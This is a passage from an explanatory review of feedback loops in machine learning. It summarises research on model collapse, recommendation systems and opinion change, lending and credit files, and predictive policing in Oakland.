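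Another possible reason is that some errors don't average out. In the Gaussian case, the errors come from random sampling and shrink as data accumulate, but the exaggeration $\delta$ in Taori and Hashimoto's formula can recur in every round, however much data there is. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) finds such an error in diffusion models, a common type of image generator. Truncation, one of the approximations involved in training and using them, is enough to make them drift from the real data, even when every round includes fresh real data.

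Results for other kinds of model also depend on their assumptions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) studies maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Under standard assumptions and with enough samples, accumulating data prevents collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero. The paper also constructs artificial cases, without those assumptions, in which the method would find the true model from real data alone but collapses arbitrarily quickly once generated data are added.

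## Recommendation systems: what simulations and experiments show

Recommendation systems are the usual example of a feedback loop between a model and people. Worries about them often combine three claims that need different evidence:

- Recommendations change what people choose.
- Those choices change what the system recommends later.
- Repetition narrows people's tastes or makes their opinions more extreme.

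A bookshop that puts its current best-seller in the window affects what a customer buys, but that purchase barely affects next month's display. A video site can adapt closely to each viewer's choices for years without changing what any of them likes.

People use "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" for any of these claims. *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) collects conflicting definitions. The activist Eli Pariser, who popularised "filter bubble" in 2011, meant "a unique universe of information for each of us", while later researchers meant a decline in the diversity of someone's recommendations. Some studies measure which news sites people visit, and others measure the political slant of the videos a site recommends. Someone who ignores one-sided recommendations and visits a range of news sites would be in a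 bubble by the second measure but not by the first.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) separates "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" more usefully. In a filter bubble, the system shows a user only limited content. An echo chamber is a change in the user, whose interest or dislike grows stronger with repeated exposure.

### Simulated users with fixed tastes

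Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. Each item had a certain value to each user, who knew on average 98% of that value in advance. In every period, ten new items appeared and each user picked one they hadn't picked before, choosing the item with the highest

$$n^{-0.8} \times P,$$

where $n$ is the item's position in the recommended list and $P$ is the part of its value that the user knows. An item in tenth place therefore has to look more than six times as good as the item in first place before a user prefers it. The effect of recommendations on choices is an assumption of this simulation, not a finding.

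They compared six ways of ordering the list. Four resemble real systems:

- Popularity ranks items by how many people have picked them.
- Content filtering matches an item's tags to a user's past choices.
- Social filtering uses the choices of a user's friends.
- Matrix factorisation is a form of collaborative filtering that infers hidden traits of users and items from everyone's choices.

The other two were a random order and an "ideal" order based on each item's true value to the user.

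Chaney and colleagues measured how similar users' choices were by pairing each user with the most similar other user, according to the recommender, and dividing the number of items both had picked by the number that at least one had picked. If two users have each picked ten items and five are the same, the result is 5/15, or a third. Some overlap is desirable, because people with similar tastes should often pick the same things, so they subtracted the overlap that those users would have had with ideal recommendations.

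When a recommender trained only once, users became slightly more similar than the ideal and then returned to it. When it retrained every period, every system except the random one made users more similar than the ideal, and the excess grew with each round without a corresponding increase in the value users got. Among randomly paired users, popularity rankings increased similarity the most and content filtering the least. Users who got less value also tended to overlap more with their nearest neighbour, which is consistent with these systems serving people with unusual tastes badly.

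How much users' choices overlap doesn't determine how unequally popular the items are. Matrix factorisation and content filtering had comparable effects on overlap, but matrix factorisation concentrated choices on fewer items.

These results show that retraining can make behaviour more uniform even if nobody's tastes change. The simulation keeps tastes fixed, so it can't test whether they change. The simulated users also can't leave, and they value a tenth cooking video as much as the first. Chaney and colleagues expect the losses to be larger if the simulation accounts for people's desire for variety.

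They support their warning about testing recommenders on the held-out part of an old log with an argument, not a simulation. Besides MovieLens, they cite Douban, a Chinese review site with popularity features, whose data should favour algorithms that use popularity.

### Popularity by accident

Burghardt and Lerman (2022), in *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, simulated a recommendation system with 4,000 users and 200 items to test whether the same items would become popular if the process started again. The system began with data on a random 0.1% of the possible user-item pairs, which is 800 observations, or about four per item. In each round it offered every user one new item, recorded whether they took it, and retrained on all the data so far.

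Four observations give little information about an item. If users take an item 25% of the time, there is a 32% chance that its first four observations are all refusals. A system that always offers what it expects each user to like most may then not offer the item for a long time. The same item could be very popular in one run and unpopular in another. Halfway through a run, popularity was a poor guide to what users liked. Occasionally offering random items made popularity more consistent between runs and the model more accurate. It also increased the number of items that users took, because the system learned more about what they liked.

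The size of this last benefit depended on the assumptions. In the main simulations, every user had the same chance of taking an item regardless of its features. When Burghardt and Lerman let this chance vary randomly between users and items, the random offers increased the number of items taken only very slightly. The simulation also ran until every user had seen every item, so bad luck only delayed an item, though it could be permanent on a real site with millions of videos.

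Even two papers about the same kind of simulation mean different things by "algorithmic confounding". Burghardt and Lerman define it as the reinforcing loop between the model and its users. Under Chaney and colleagues' definition, a site that perfectly corrected its model for its own influence would have no confounding, even if its recommendations and its users still influenced each other.

### When changing tastes are an assumption

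Jiang and colleagues let tastes change. In their simulation, a user's interest in item $a$ at time $t$ is a number $\mu_t(a)$, and the probability of a click is $1/(1+e^{-\mu_t(a)})$. A click moves the interest by $\delta(a)$, and ignoring the item moves it by the same amount in the opposite direction. At an interest of 1, the user clicks 73% of the time, so if $\delta$ is 0.01, each showing raises the interest by about 0.005 on average. At $-1$, the user clicks 27% of the time, and the interest falls at the same rate. Both interest and dislike therefore tend to grow.

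Jiang and colleagues call the process weakly degenerate if interest at some point moves arbitrarily far from where it started, and strongly degenerate if it moves away for good:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\|\mu_t-\mu_0\| = \infty \quad\text{or}\quad \lim_{t\to\infty}\|\mu_t-\mu_0\| = \infty.$$

They prove that weak degeneracy occurs if, roughly, interest above some level always has a chance of rising further and interest below it always has a chance of falling further. Even an interest that drifts up and down at random meets this condition. Their condition for strong degeneracy also requires that interest changes by a limited amount at each step and that, at extreme levels, it becomes more extreme on average.

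In their simulation, an item is strongly degenerate only if $\delta$ is positive, although they say that every item is. They drew $\delta$ at random between $-0.01$ and 0.01, so for about half the items a click reduces interest, as if the user had tired of the item. Interest in these items tends to return to zero. It would still stray arbitrarily far if the simulation ran forever, but this would take an astronomically long time.

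The system showed five items at a time. Interests became extreme fastest when it chose the items with the largest $\delta$, more slowly when it chose those the user currently liked most, and more slowly still with two bandit algorithms that also explored. They became extreme even with random recommendations, though most slowly. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the recommender can only speed up or slow down a tendency that comes from the user. This must be true in their model because its rule for how interest changes includes that tendency.

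Their proposed remedy is to keep adding new items so that the site never has to show any item endlessly. This works only if interest in a new item doesn't depend on interest in similar old ones. If every baking video strengthens the same interest in baking, new baking videos won't help. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) makes a related objection, that treating users and items as independent is inconsistent with how collaborative filtering works.

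A different assumption about people leads to a different outcome. *Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society* points out that people get bored with recommendations that are too similar and click on something else, so the system offers more variety. This balancing feedback tends towards a moderate amount of personalisation. Researchers have to study people to find out which assumption is closer to the truth.

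### Popularity counts and the top search result

The clearest evidence that a display changes choices comes from Music Lab, a website where people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) randomly assigned the site's 14,341 visitors to different versions of it. About a fifth saw no information about other people's choices. The rest were split among eight separate copies of the site, called "worlds", which all started with zero downloads. These visitors saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song.

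Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, report two experiments, lasting 69 and 83 days. In the first, the site listed songs in random order with their download counts. In the second, it still showed the counts but sorted the songs by them. Visitors had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song in the first experiment and almost 50% in the second. For a song of middling popularity, the chance was about 7% in the first and about 5% in the second.

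Success also became more unequal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song gets the same number of downloads and close to 1 if a single song gets them all, ranged from 0.45 to 0.56 in the second experiment's worlds, compared with 0.19 among visitors who couldn't see the counts. Different songs succeeded in different worlds, although the best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. Sorting the songs seems to have made success about 50% less predictable than showing the counts alone did, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

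Each world contained a complete feedback loop, in which downloads changed the songs' counts and order, and these changed later downloads. The researchers decided how downloads would affect the display, so Music Lab shows what such a loop can do but not how real platforms behave. Everyone in a world also saw the same counts, so there was no personalisation.

*Leading the Herd Astray* describes a follow-up with 12,207 participants, in which the researchers reversed the songs' displayed popularity so that the least downloaded appeared to be the most downloaded. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. This is a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's original sense, because the researchers knew the initial information was false. But the reversal didn't last for the market as a whole.

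In *An engine not a camera: Measuring performative power of online search*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how a search result's position affects clicks on working commercial search engines. They gave 85 volunteers a browser extension that randomly rearranged some of their search results before the page appeared. Over five months, the extension recorded about 57,000 clicks, almost all of them on Google.

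Moving the top result down one place reduced the share of searches in which people clicked on it from 43% to 24%. Moving it down two places reduced that share by 27 percentage points, or more than half. Google's performative power over clicks on that result was therefore at least 0.27 for these volunteers. The effect was larger still on the 3% of searches where Google displayed a shopping box. The combination of a lower position, advertisements and the box reduced clicks on the top result by 66%.

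The study was a response to a case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service. The Commission had found a similar effect in Britain for a move of two places, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to the 85 people the researchers recruited personally.

Whichever result came first got the most clicks, so a search engine that ranked by clicks alone would tend to keep its existing order. But Google's order also reflected real differences between the results. Its usual top result got more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when the extension moved either of them there.

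Position matters less in some settings. *Performative Power* (2022) cites a study in which moving a search advertisement from the second slot to the first added about half a click per hundred displays to a baseline of 2.3, an increase of 21%. The results of all these experiments could occur without any change in what people like. Someone who trusts Google or is in a hurry may click on whatever comes first.

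### How long YouTube's recommendations reflect past viewing

Most recommenders are designed so that users' choices affect later recommendations. Stray and colleagues note that automated accounts (bots) that watch one type of video on YouTube or TikTok are generally shown more of it. It is harder to determine whether the system takes viewers further in that direction than they would have gone themselves.

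*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) separates the effect of recommendations from that of users' own choices. Its bots first watched the videos that a real person had watched. One bot then continued to copy that person's choices, while others followed YouTube's recommendations according to fixed rules. The bots that followed recommendations watched fewer partisan videos than the ones that copied people, especially when the person watched a lot of them.

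They also had bots with partisan histories switch to moderate videos. After about 30 videos, the sidebar recommendations no longer reflected the earlier partisan viewing, regardless of how much the bots had done. The home page changed more gradually. This confirms that viewing changes later recommendations, but suggests that the sidebar's part in the feedback loop depends mainly on recent viewing.

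Hosseinmardi and colleagues limit their conclusion to the period since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. Results may also differ on other platforms. *Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society* cites a 2021 study that found YouTube recommending increasingly extreme material but found no similar loop on Reddit or Gab. Bots also have no opinions to change. If recommendations slowly made a person more partisan, a bot copying that person would copy the change too, and researchers using this method would attribute it to the person's own preferences.

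### Whether feeds change opinions

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu et al., 2025) reports four experiments that tested people instead of bots. Nearly 9,000 participants used a site that imitated YouTube, where the researchers controlled how partisan the recommendations were. More partisan recommendations substantially changed what people watched but had little effect on their political attitudes. Participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the experiments are much better evidence about short-term effects than long-term ones.

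Two experiments during the 2020 American election lasted longer, at three months each. Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, studied about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, and showed some of them the newest posts first instead of their usual feeds. Those users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts, but their polarisation didn't change significantly. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues studied about 23,000 Facebook users, and cut how much some users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. They found no measurable effect on any of eight sets of attitudes, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims.

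Two experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. The first used a browser extension, which lets researchers study a feed without the platform's cooperation. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) describes how the extension intercepts the posts, a separate model rescores them, and the browser displays them in the new order. In 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported using this method with 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. They moved posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms up or down the feed. Seeing fewer of these posts made participants feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel about two points colder.

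In the second experiment, which Germain Gauthier and colleagues published in 2026, almost 5,000 Americans used either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on some current issues, such as the criminal investigations of Donald Trump, but those who switched away from it did not become less conservative on them. Neither switch significantly affected hostility between parties.

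The results from X support the claim that feeds can influence opinions, but not necessarily that they create echo chambers. An echo chamber should strengthen people's existing views, moving conservatives and liberals further apart. Gauthier and colleagues found an overall shift in one direction, which they link to the algorithm's promotion of conservative posts. A newspaper could have a similar effect by changing its editorial line, without personalising anything.

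### What short experiments can miss

Three months may be too short to detect a slow loop. Suppose that years of using a feed have made people one standard deviation more partisan than they would otherwise be, and that each week 1% of this difference would disappear without the feed. An experiment that turns the feed off for 12 weeks would find a difference of

$$1 - 0.99^{12} \approx 0.11$$

standard deviations. With 23,000 people in two equal groups, the standard error of a simple comparison is about 0.013, so the researchers would almost certainly notice. This is the main reply to the objection: if feeds had large effects on most people, experiments of this size should have found at least part of them.

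The reply is weaker if opinions are more persistent. If only 0.1% of the difference disappeared each week, the effect measured in the experiment would be about 0.012 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. A loop this slow would take about 13 years to reach half of its eventual effect. The experiments therefore make large, fast effects on the average user unlikely, but large effects that build up slowly are still possible.

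The asymmetry that Gauthier and colleagues found is another reason for caution about experiments that turn an algorithm off. The algorithmic feed led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching to a chronological feed, so part of the algorithm's influence remained. The Facebook and Instagram users had also added friends and followed accounts before the experiments began.

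Stray and colleagues add that an average can hide a large effect on a few people. Experiments that compare individual users also can't detect an influence that both groups share. Creators adjust what they produce to suit what a recommender promotes, and this changes what is available to everyone. If angrier posts spread further and politicians respond by writing more of them, people with chronological feeds will see those posts too.

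### Measuring the whole circuit

To establish that recommendations cause an echo chamber, researchers would have to measure what people engage with, what the system shows them and what they think, and show how each affects the next. Stray and colleagues conclude that there is some evidence for each link, but that the effects are often small and the studies measure different things. For example, the results of a bot study on the slant of videos can't simply be combined with those of a survey on party loyalty. Stray and colleagues propose a series of experiments on one platform that all use the same measures, such as how extreme the videos are and how far viewers sympathise with violence.

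In April 2023 they knew of no study that had measured the full feedback loop for a recommender with real users, and none of the later experiments described here has done so. Gauthier and colleagues come closest, because they observed the same people's feeds and opinions, and which accounts those people followed. But users may have followed activists because X showed them the activists' posts, not because their opinions had changed. The experiment therefore supports a loop between the feed and people's behaviour, but doesn't show that changes in opinion are part of it.

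## Lending: missing repayment records, interest rates and credit scores

Papers on performative prediction often use lending as an example, usually with invented numbers, as in the loan example above. Real lenders have tested parts of that example, in some cases by approving applicants or setting interest rates at random. The example combines up to four claims: that lenders can't see whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, that high interest causes defaults, that a default on someone's credit file leads to further trouble, and that applicants game their scores. Any of these can be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

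### Guessing what refused applicants would have done

Lenders call their attempts to fill in the missing repayments "reject inference". *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) compares the main methods. The crudest is to count every refused applicant as a defaulter. Hard cutoff augmentation scores refused applicants with a model trained on approved ones, and counts those above a chosen level of risk as defaulters. Parcelling divides refused applicants into groups by score and assigns each group a default rate, which the lender can set higher than the rate among approved applicants with similar scores. Reweighting trains the model only on approved applicants, giving more weight to those who resemble the whole population.

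All of these methods depend on an assumption about how rejected applicants would have repaid, which the lender never observed. Suppose 1,000 applicants have the same score, and the lender approves 600 of them, of whom 60 default. If the other 400 were no riskier, 40 of them would have defaulted. But if loan officers refused them because of something the model doesn't use, such as a court judgment over an unpaid debt, perhaps 120 would have. Parcelling allows the lender to enter either figure, but the lender's records are consistent with both.

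A lender can check whether its refusals were correct by approving some people it would normally refuse. Monedo, an online lender, did this in Spain by approving 1,967 applicants for small loans at random. Of these, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the customers it had approved in the normal way. Monedo had historically accepted 20 to 40% of applicants. If the rate was 30%, about 78% of the people it refused would have fallen that far behind, and roughly one in five would not. Most refusals therefore seem to have been correct, unlike those of the invented lender that neglected a group in which 80% would have repaid.

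Kozodoi and colleagues used the random loans to test models trained with each method. A model that ignored refused applicants had an AUC of 0.798. Counting them all as defaulters reduced the AUC to 0.668, while hard cutoffs, parcelling and reweighting each gave about 0.804. The researchers' own method, which adds only a carefully chosen subset of refused applicants, reached 0.817. When the lender accepted the safest 20 to 40% of applicants, this method reduced the share of bad loans from 23.9% to 22.1%.

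The missing outcomes had a more harmful effect on the lender's estimate of how good its model was. When the researchers tested the model only on approved applicants, the AUC was typically off by 0.12. They reduced this error to 0.01 by also including refused applicants, with outcomes drawn at random according to their existing scores. In a simulation, testing on approved applicants suggested that about 1% of new loans would go bad, but the true figure was 21%. Monedo is only one lender in a very risky market, though, and the simulations suggest that the problem shrinks as a lender accepts more of its applicants.

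### Thin files

Lenders also know little about people with "thin" credit files, which show few loans or only a short history. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used credit reports for 50 million people to study how well a widely used American credit score predicted default. They looked at whether refused mortgage applicants defaulted on other debts, such as car loans, because these applicants had no mortgage repayments to study.

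The credit score was 7 to 9% less predictive, measured by AUC, for minority or low-income mortgage applicants than for others. Training a separate model for each group hardly narrowed the gap. Differences in applicants' credit files, such as the number of loans they covered, explained about half of it. A better model therefore can't close most of the gap, because the files lack the necessary information.

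A noisy score can harm reliable borrowers even if it is right on average. Suppose 80% of a group repay, and a lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 90%. Based on one applicant's file alone, the estimate is 95%, so the lender approves if the file is reliable. But if the file is so thin that the lender gives it and the group average equal weight, the estimate falls to 87.5% and the lender refuses. The applicant then has no chance to build a thicker file.

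Blattner and Nelson call this persistence "credit score hysteresis". Their evidence that thin files predict poorly is strong, but the claim that refusals keep files thin over time is an inference. They also estimate that making scores equally precise would roughly halve the gap in approval rates, though this estimate comes from a model of mortgage lenders' decisions rather than from a lender that tried it.

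### Interest rates set at random

High interest rates and default often go together, but this doesn't show that one causes the other, because lenders charge more to people who already look risky. A high rate may also put off people who expect to repay in full, leaving a riskier group to accept the loan. Economists call this adverse selection, and distinguish it from moral hazard, in which the terms of a loan change how a given borrower behaves.

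*Observing Unobservables* (Karlan and Zinman, 2009) reports an experiment designed to separate the two. In 2003, a South African lender that typically charged about 200% a year wrote to 57,533 former customers and offered each a randomly chosen interest rate. After a customer applied and a loan officer approved the loan, software revealed the rate the customer would actually pay. For 41% of borrowers, this was lower than the rate in the letter.

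Suppose a lender mails some people an offer of a loan at 10% a month and others an offer at 6%. After people accept the 10% offer, the lender lowers the rate to 6% for some of them. These borrowers all accepted the same offer, so a difference in defaults between those who pay 10% and those who pay 6% shows how the rate affects default. Everyone who pays 6% faces the same terms, so a difference in defaults between those who had accepted 10% and those who had accepted 6% shows how the offer affected who borrowed.

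In all, 4,348 people took out loans. Neither effect was large. Cutting the rate people paid by one percentage point a month, or about 12 points a year, reduced the share of months in which they were behind from 22% to about 21.4%, a drop that was only marginally significant. It had almost no effect on how many loans went to debt collection. People who had accepted higher offers defaulted slightly more, but this difference was never significant.

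The lender also told a random 47% of borrowers that they could keep their low rate on new loans for a year if they repaid this one. This promise reduced default by 13 to 21%, depending on the measure. In their summary, Karlan and Zinman attribute "perhaps 13% to 21% of default" to moral hazard. This figure reflects the effect of having a low future rate to lose, though it is easy to misread as the effect of the current rate. All the borrowers had repaid earlier loans well, so newer customers might have reacted differently.

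Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards*, did study newer customers. A Mexican bank randomly assigned annual interest rates of 15, 25, 35 or 45% to 144,000 existing cardholders for 26 months from March 2007. Because they already had the card, the new rates couldn't affect who took one out. Cutting the rate from 45% to 15% reduced default by 2.5 percentage points, from an overall rate of 19%. Regulators at Mexico's central bank had predicted a drop of 8.6 points. The cut had no effect on default among the newest cardholders, who defaulted most often.

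Losing a job raised default by 7.6 percentage points over 18 months, about seven times the effect of the 30-point difference in interest rates over the same period. But the effects were similar per peso of lost income or extra payments. The rate cut probably did little because it freed up little cash for borrowers, so the same cut could matter more on a large loan.

The bank also varied the minimum monthly payment. Doubling it raised the default rate by 0.8 points during the experiment but lowered it by 1 point afterwards, perhaps because people had paid off more debt. A lender that retrained its model on the first two years of data would have learned the short-term effect and missed the later fall in defaults.

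*Measuring the Welfare Cost of Asymmetric Information in Consumer Credit Markets* (DeFusco, Tang and Yannelis, 2021) reports a similar experiment with about 11,000 approved applicants at a Chinese online lender. Raising the offered rate by 10 percentage points reduced the share who took the loan by about 4 points and raised the share of debt the lender wrote off by about 1 point. The rise in write-offs combines the rate's effect on borrowers with its effect on who borrows. This combined effect is the right one for studying how a lender's pricing changes its next dataset, though combining the two is a drawback for studying whether high rates harm borrowers.

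*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) models a lender whose data change only when the mix of borrowers changes. When rates rise, safer borrowers leave, and the lender retrains its model on a riskier group. The test data are synthetic, so the results don't add to the evidence from South Africa or China about how many borrowers leave.

Getting a loan at all can also change whether someone falls behind on debts. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) represents this effect with a number, $\lambda$, which is positive if the extra debt makes default more likely and negative if the cash makes it less likely. When a lender moves its approval cutoff, only the applicants between the old and new cutoffs get a different decision. If they make up 10% of applicants and a loan raises each one's risk of default by 5 percentage points, the default rate across all applicants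 changes by half a percentage point. The paper uses lending as an illustration and does not estimate $\lambda$.

### What an entry in a credit file does

After a default, a credit bureau adds an entry to the person's file and their score falls. People with such entries differ from people without them in many ways, so comparing the two groups can't isolate the entry's effect. But most countries require bureaus to delete old entries after a fixed time, and nothing else about a person has to change on that day.

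American credit bureaus delete Chapter 13 bankruptcies from people's records after seven years and Chapter 7 bankruptcies after ten. Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2019), in *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, compared the two groups around the seventh year. Their borrowing had followed almost identical paths until then. Deletion raised the average credit score by 9 points, from 594. Three years later, it had raised people's credit card limits by \$1,328, or almost half, and their card balances by \$781. The share with a mortgage rose by 2 percentage points within a year, from 41%.

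The bankruptcy entry had clearly been restricting credit, but it had also been informative about risk. Over the next three years, 19.3% of people who had never filed for bankruptcy fell behind on a credit card. People with similar scores whose bankruptcy entry had recently been deleted were 5.2 percentage points more likely to do so. Some of this difference could come from the extra borrowing that deletion allowed, but the difference suggests that lenders' caution wasn't based simply on a false belief like the rumour about Merton's bank.

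Many American employers check credit reports, so a bad entry might also make it harder for people to get a job and therefore to repay. Using tax records for 3.5 million people, Dobbie and colleagues found almost no evidence of this. They could rule out a rise in employment of more than 0.4 percentage points in the three years after the entry was deleted.

By contrast, *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* (Bos, Breza and Liberman, 2018) estimates that one extra year of negative credit information in Sweden reduced employment by 3 percentage points and annual earnings by \$1,000. The people studied had defaulted on pawnshop loans and may not be typical. Dobbie and colleagues suggest another explanation for the difference: far fewer Swedes than Americans are behind on their debts, so a Swedish employer may take a bad entry more seriously.

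These results show that a default reduces later credit, and in Sweden perhaps employment. The loop is reinforcing only if the lost credit or employment also causes more defaults. *Should Defaults Be Forgotten?* (Bos and Nakamura, 2014) comes closest to testing this. Swedish credit bureaus used to delete old records of missed payments at the end of the year, on average three and a half years after the missed payment. From October 2003, they had to delete them after exactly three years.

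After bad entries were deleted, people's credit limits nearly doubled and their scores stayed better for at least two and a half years. This fits the idea that the entries had been holding people back. In David Musto's 2004 study of American bankruptcies, by contrast, scores rose after deletion but later fell again. But Swedish borrowers whose entries disappeared sooner defaulted more often, perhaps because defaulting now had milder consequences for them. Banks also became stricter when they learned of the change, and total defaults didn't rise. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that a bad entry generally causes further defaults, and some of its results suggest that the threat of a bad entry prevents defaults.

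Deleting many entries at once can also affect people who never defaulted. In 2012, Chile made bureaus stop reporting the defaults of 2.8 million people, a fifth of its adults. *The Equilibrium Effects of Asymmetric Information* (Liberman, Neilson and colleagues, 2018) shows that such a policy could in theory raise or lower total borrowing. Lenders who can't identify past defaulters may lend more to them but less to everyone else.

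### Gaming a score

To use strategic classification, a lender has to know how hard it is for applicants to change their data, and lenders rarely know this. Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight measured it in a field experiment in Kenya, described in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). Digital lenders there score applicants partly on how they use their phones. The researchers built an app that recorded similar data, and paid participants to change particular habits, such as how often they called or texted, to find out how hard each one was to change.

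They then offered people money if a rule classified them in a certain way, for instance as having a high income. People changed how they used their phones, particularly when the researchers revealed the rule. A rule that relied less on easily changed habits then predicted better than one from ordinary machine learning. This approach changes which characteristics count, whereas the school sets a higher cutoff for books.

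The participants were playing for small payments, not loans, so the experiment shows that people can and will game a phone-based score, but not how many real applicants do. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) tests a method for controlling errors in credit approval, but it doesn't measure this either because, like the earlier credit simulation, it adds assumed reactions to real data.

### A fairness rule that lowers scores

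In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), Lydia Liu and colleagues modelled how lending decisions change credit scores. They examined whether a rule meant to help a disadvantaged group could leave it worse off. This can happen because borrowers' scores fall when they can't repay their loans. Kehrenberg and colleagues count this as an example of performative prediction.

Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. For someone who repays with probability $p$, the expected change is

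$$75p - 150(1-p) = 225p - 150,$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above two-thirds. The lender earns \$100 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses \$400 on each default, so it makes money only if $p$ is above 80%.

Group A has 4,000 people and group B has 1,000. "Safe" applicants repay 90% of the time and "risky" ones 50%. Safe applicants make up 70% of group A but only 20% of group B. Without intervention, the lender approves only the safe applicants. Their scores rise by 52.5 points on average, which raises group B's average score by 10.5 points.

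Suppose a regulator requires the lender to approve the same share of each group, a rule called demographic parity. The lender could approve 20% of both groups and earn \$50,000. It earns more, \$75,000, by approving 70% of both, even though it loses money on 500 risky applicants in group B. Those applicants' credit scores fall by an average of 37.5 points. Group B's average score therefore falls by 8.25 points, although more of its members now get loans.

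The same rule can also help group B. If risky applicants repaid 75% of the time, the lender would still lose money on them, but their scores would rise by 18.75 points on average. Group B's average would rise by almost 20 points, nearly twice as much as without the rule. Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity can raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. They prove the same for equal opportunity, a rule that requires equal approval rates among people who would repay.

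They also applied the model to American credit scores from 2003. Demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers if a default cost the lender four times what a repayment earned, but not if it cost ten times as much, because the lender then approved fewer people. The scores and repayment rates were real, but the score changes of 75 points for a repayment and 150 for a default were assumptions, and no lender adopted the rule. The assumptions matter, since the risky loans in the example would leave group B's average unchanged if a default lowered a score by only 75 points. The model also covers only one round of lending, without retraining.

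### How large the effects are

Interest rates affect default, but much less than the usual example suggests. Suppose a lender adds one percentage point of interest for each point of predicted default risk. Each added point would raise actual default by about 0.08 points, judging by the Mexican experiment, or about 0.1, judging by the Chinese one, which includes the change in who borrows. In the loan example above, the figure was 0.5, and retraining doubled the default rate from 10% to 20%. With 0.08 or 0.1, the default rate would settle at about 11%. If the lender added three points of interest for each point of risk, it would reach about 13 to 14%. These calculations assume that the effect is the same for everyone, but it was different for the newest Mexican cardholders.

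Missing repayment records are the best-established channel, because a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. With these records missing, Monedo had a recorded default rate of 39%, when the rate among all applicants was 66%. Estimating the missing repayments improved Monedo's model only slightly, so lending at random was mainly useful for measuring how well the model worked.

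Entries in credit files also have large effects on credit, since deleting an old bankruptcy raised card limits by almost half. Whether they cause further defaults is less clear. If an extra year of bad information puts 3% of people out of work, as in Sweden, and losing a job raises default by 7.6 percentage points, as in Mexico, the entry would raise default by only about 0.2 points through lost jobs. This estimate crudely combines two countries and leaves out the direct effect of losing access to credit, which could raise or lower default.

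Gaming has the weakest evidence from actual lending, since none of these studies measures how it affects a lender's defaults.

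## Policing: patrols, recorded crime and the next day's patrols

Police records, like lenders' records, have gaps. Officers may never learn of a drug deal on a street they don't patrol, but many burglary victims call the police regardless of where officers patrol. How much patrols affect crime records therefore depends on the type of crime.

Place-based predictive policing uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. One of the best-known American products was PredPol, whose algorithm came from models of earthquake aftershocks. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, divide a city into squares 150 metres across and estimate the rate of crime in square $n$ at time $t$ as

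$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\omega e^{-\omega(t-t_i)}.$$

Here $\mu_n$ is the square's long-term rate and the $t_i$ are the times of earlier crimes there. Each crime triggers $\theta$ more on average, and the extra risk fades at a rate of $\omega$. If $\theta$ is 0.2 and $\omega$ is 0.1 per day, the expected number of crimes per day is about 0.018 higher one day after a burglary, but only 0.001 higher after a month. For each shift, the software maps the 20 squares with the highest rates, and officers visit them when they have time.

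This formula doesn't account for where the police have been. It treats crimes that residents report the same as crimes that patrols discover, although only the latter depend on where patrols go. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), around 80% of reports come from victims or witnesses and about 6% from police on the scene. Drug possession is different because there is usually no victim to call the police.

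### Drug crime in Oakland

The best-known study of bias in these predictions uses drug crime for this reason. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac compared police records from Oakland, California, with an estimate of how many people in each part of the city used drugs. The estimate didn't depend on policing. It combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, which is a computer-generated list of residents that matches the city's demographics.

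Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times more drug arrests than the areas outside them. Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the drug-crime records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have marked each square. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and residents of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all three groups.

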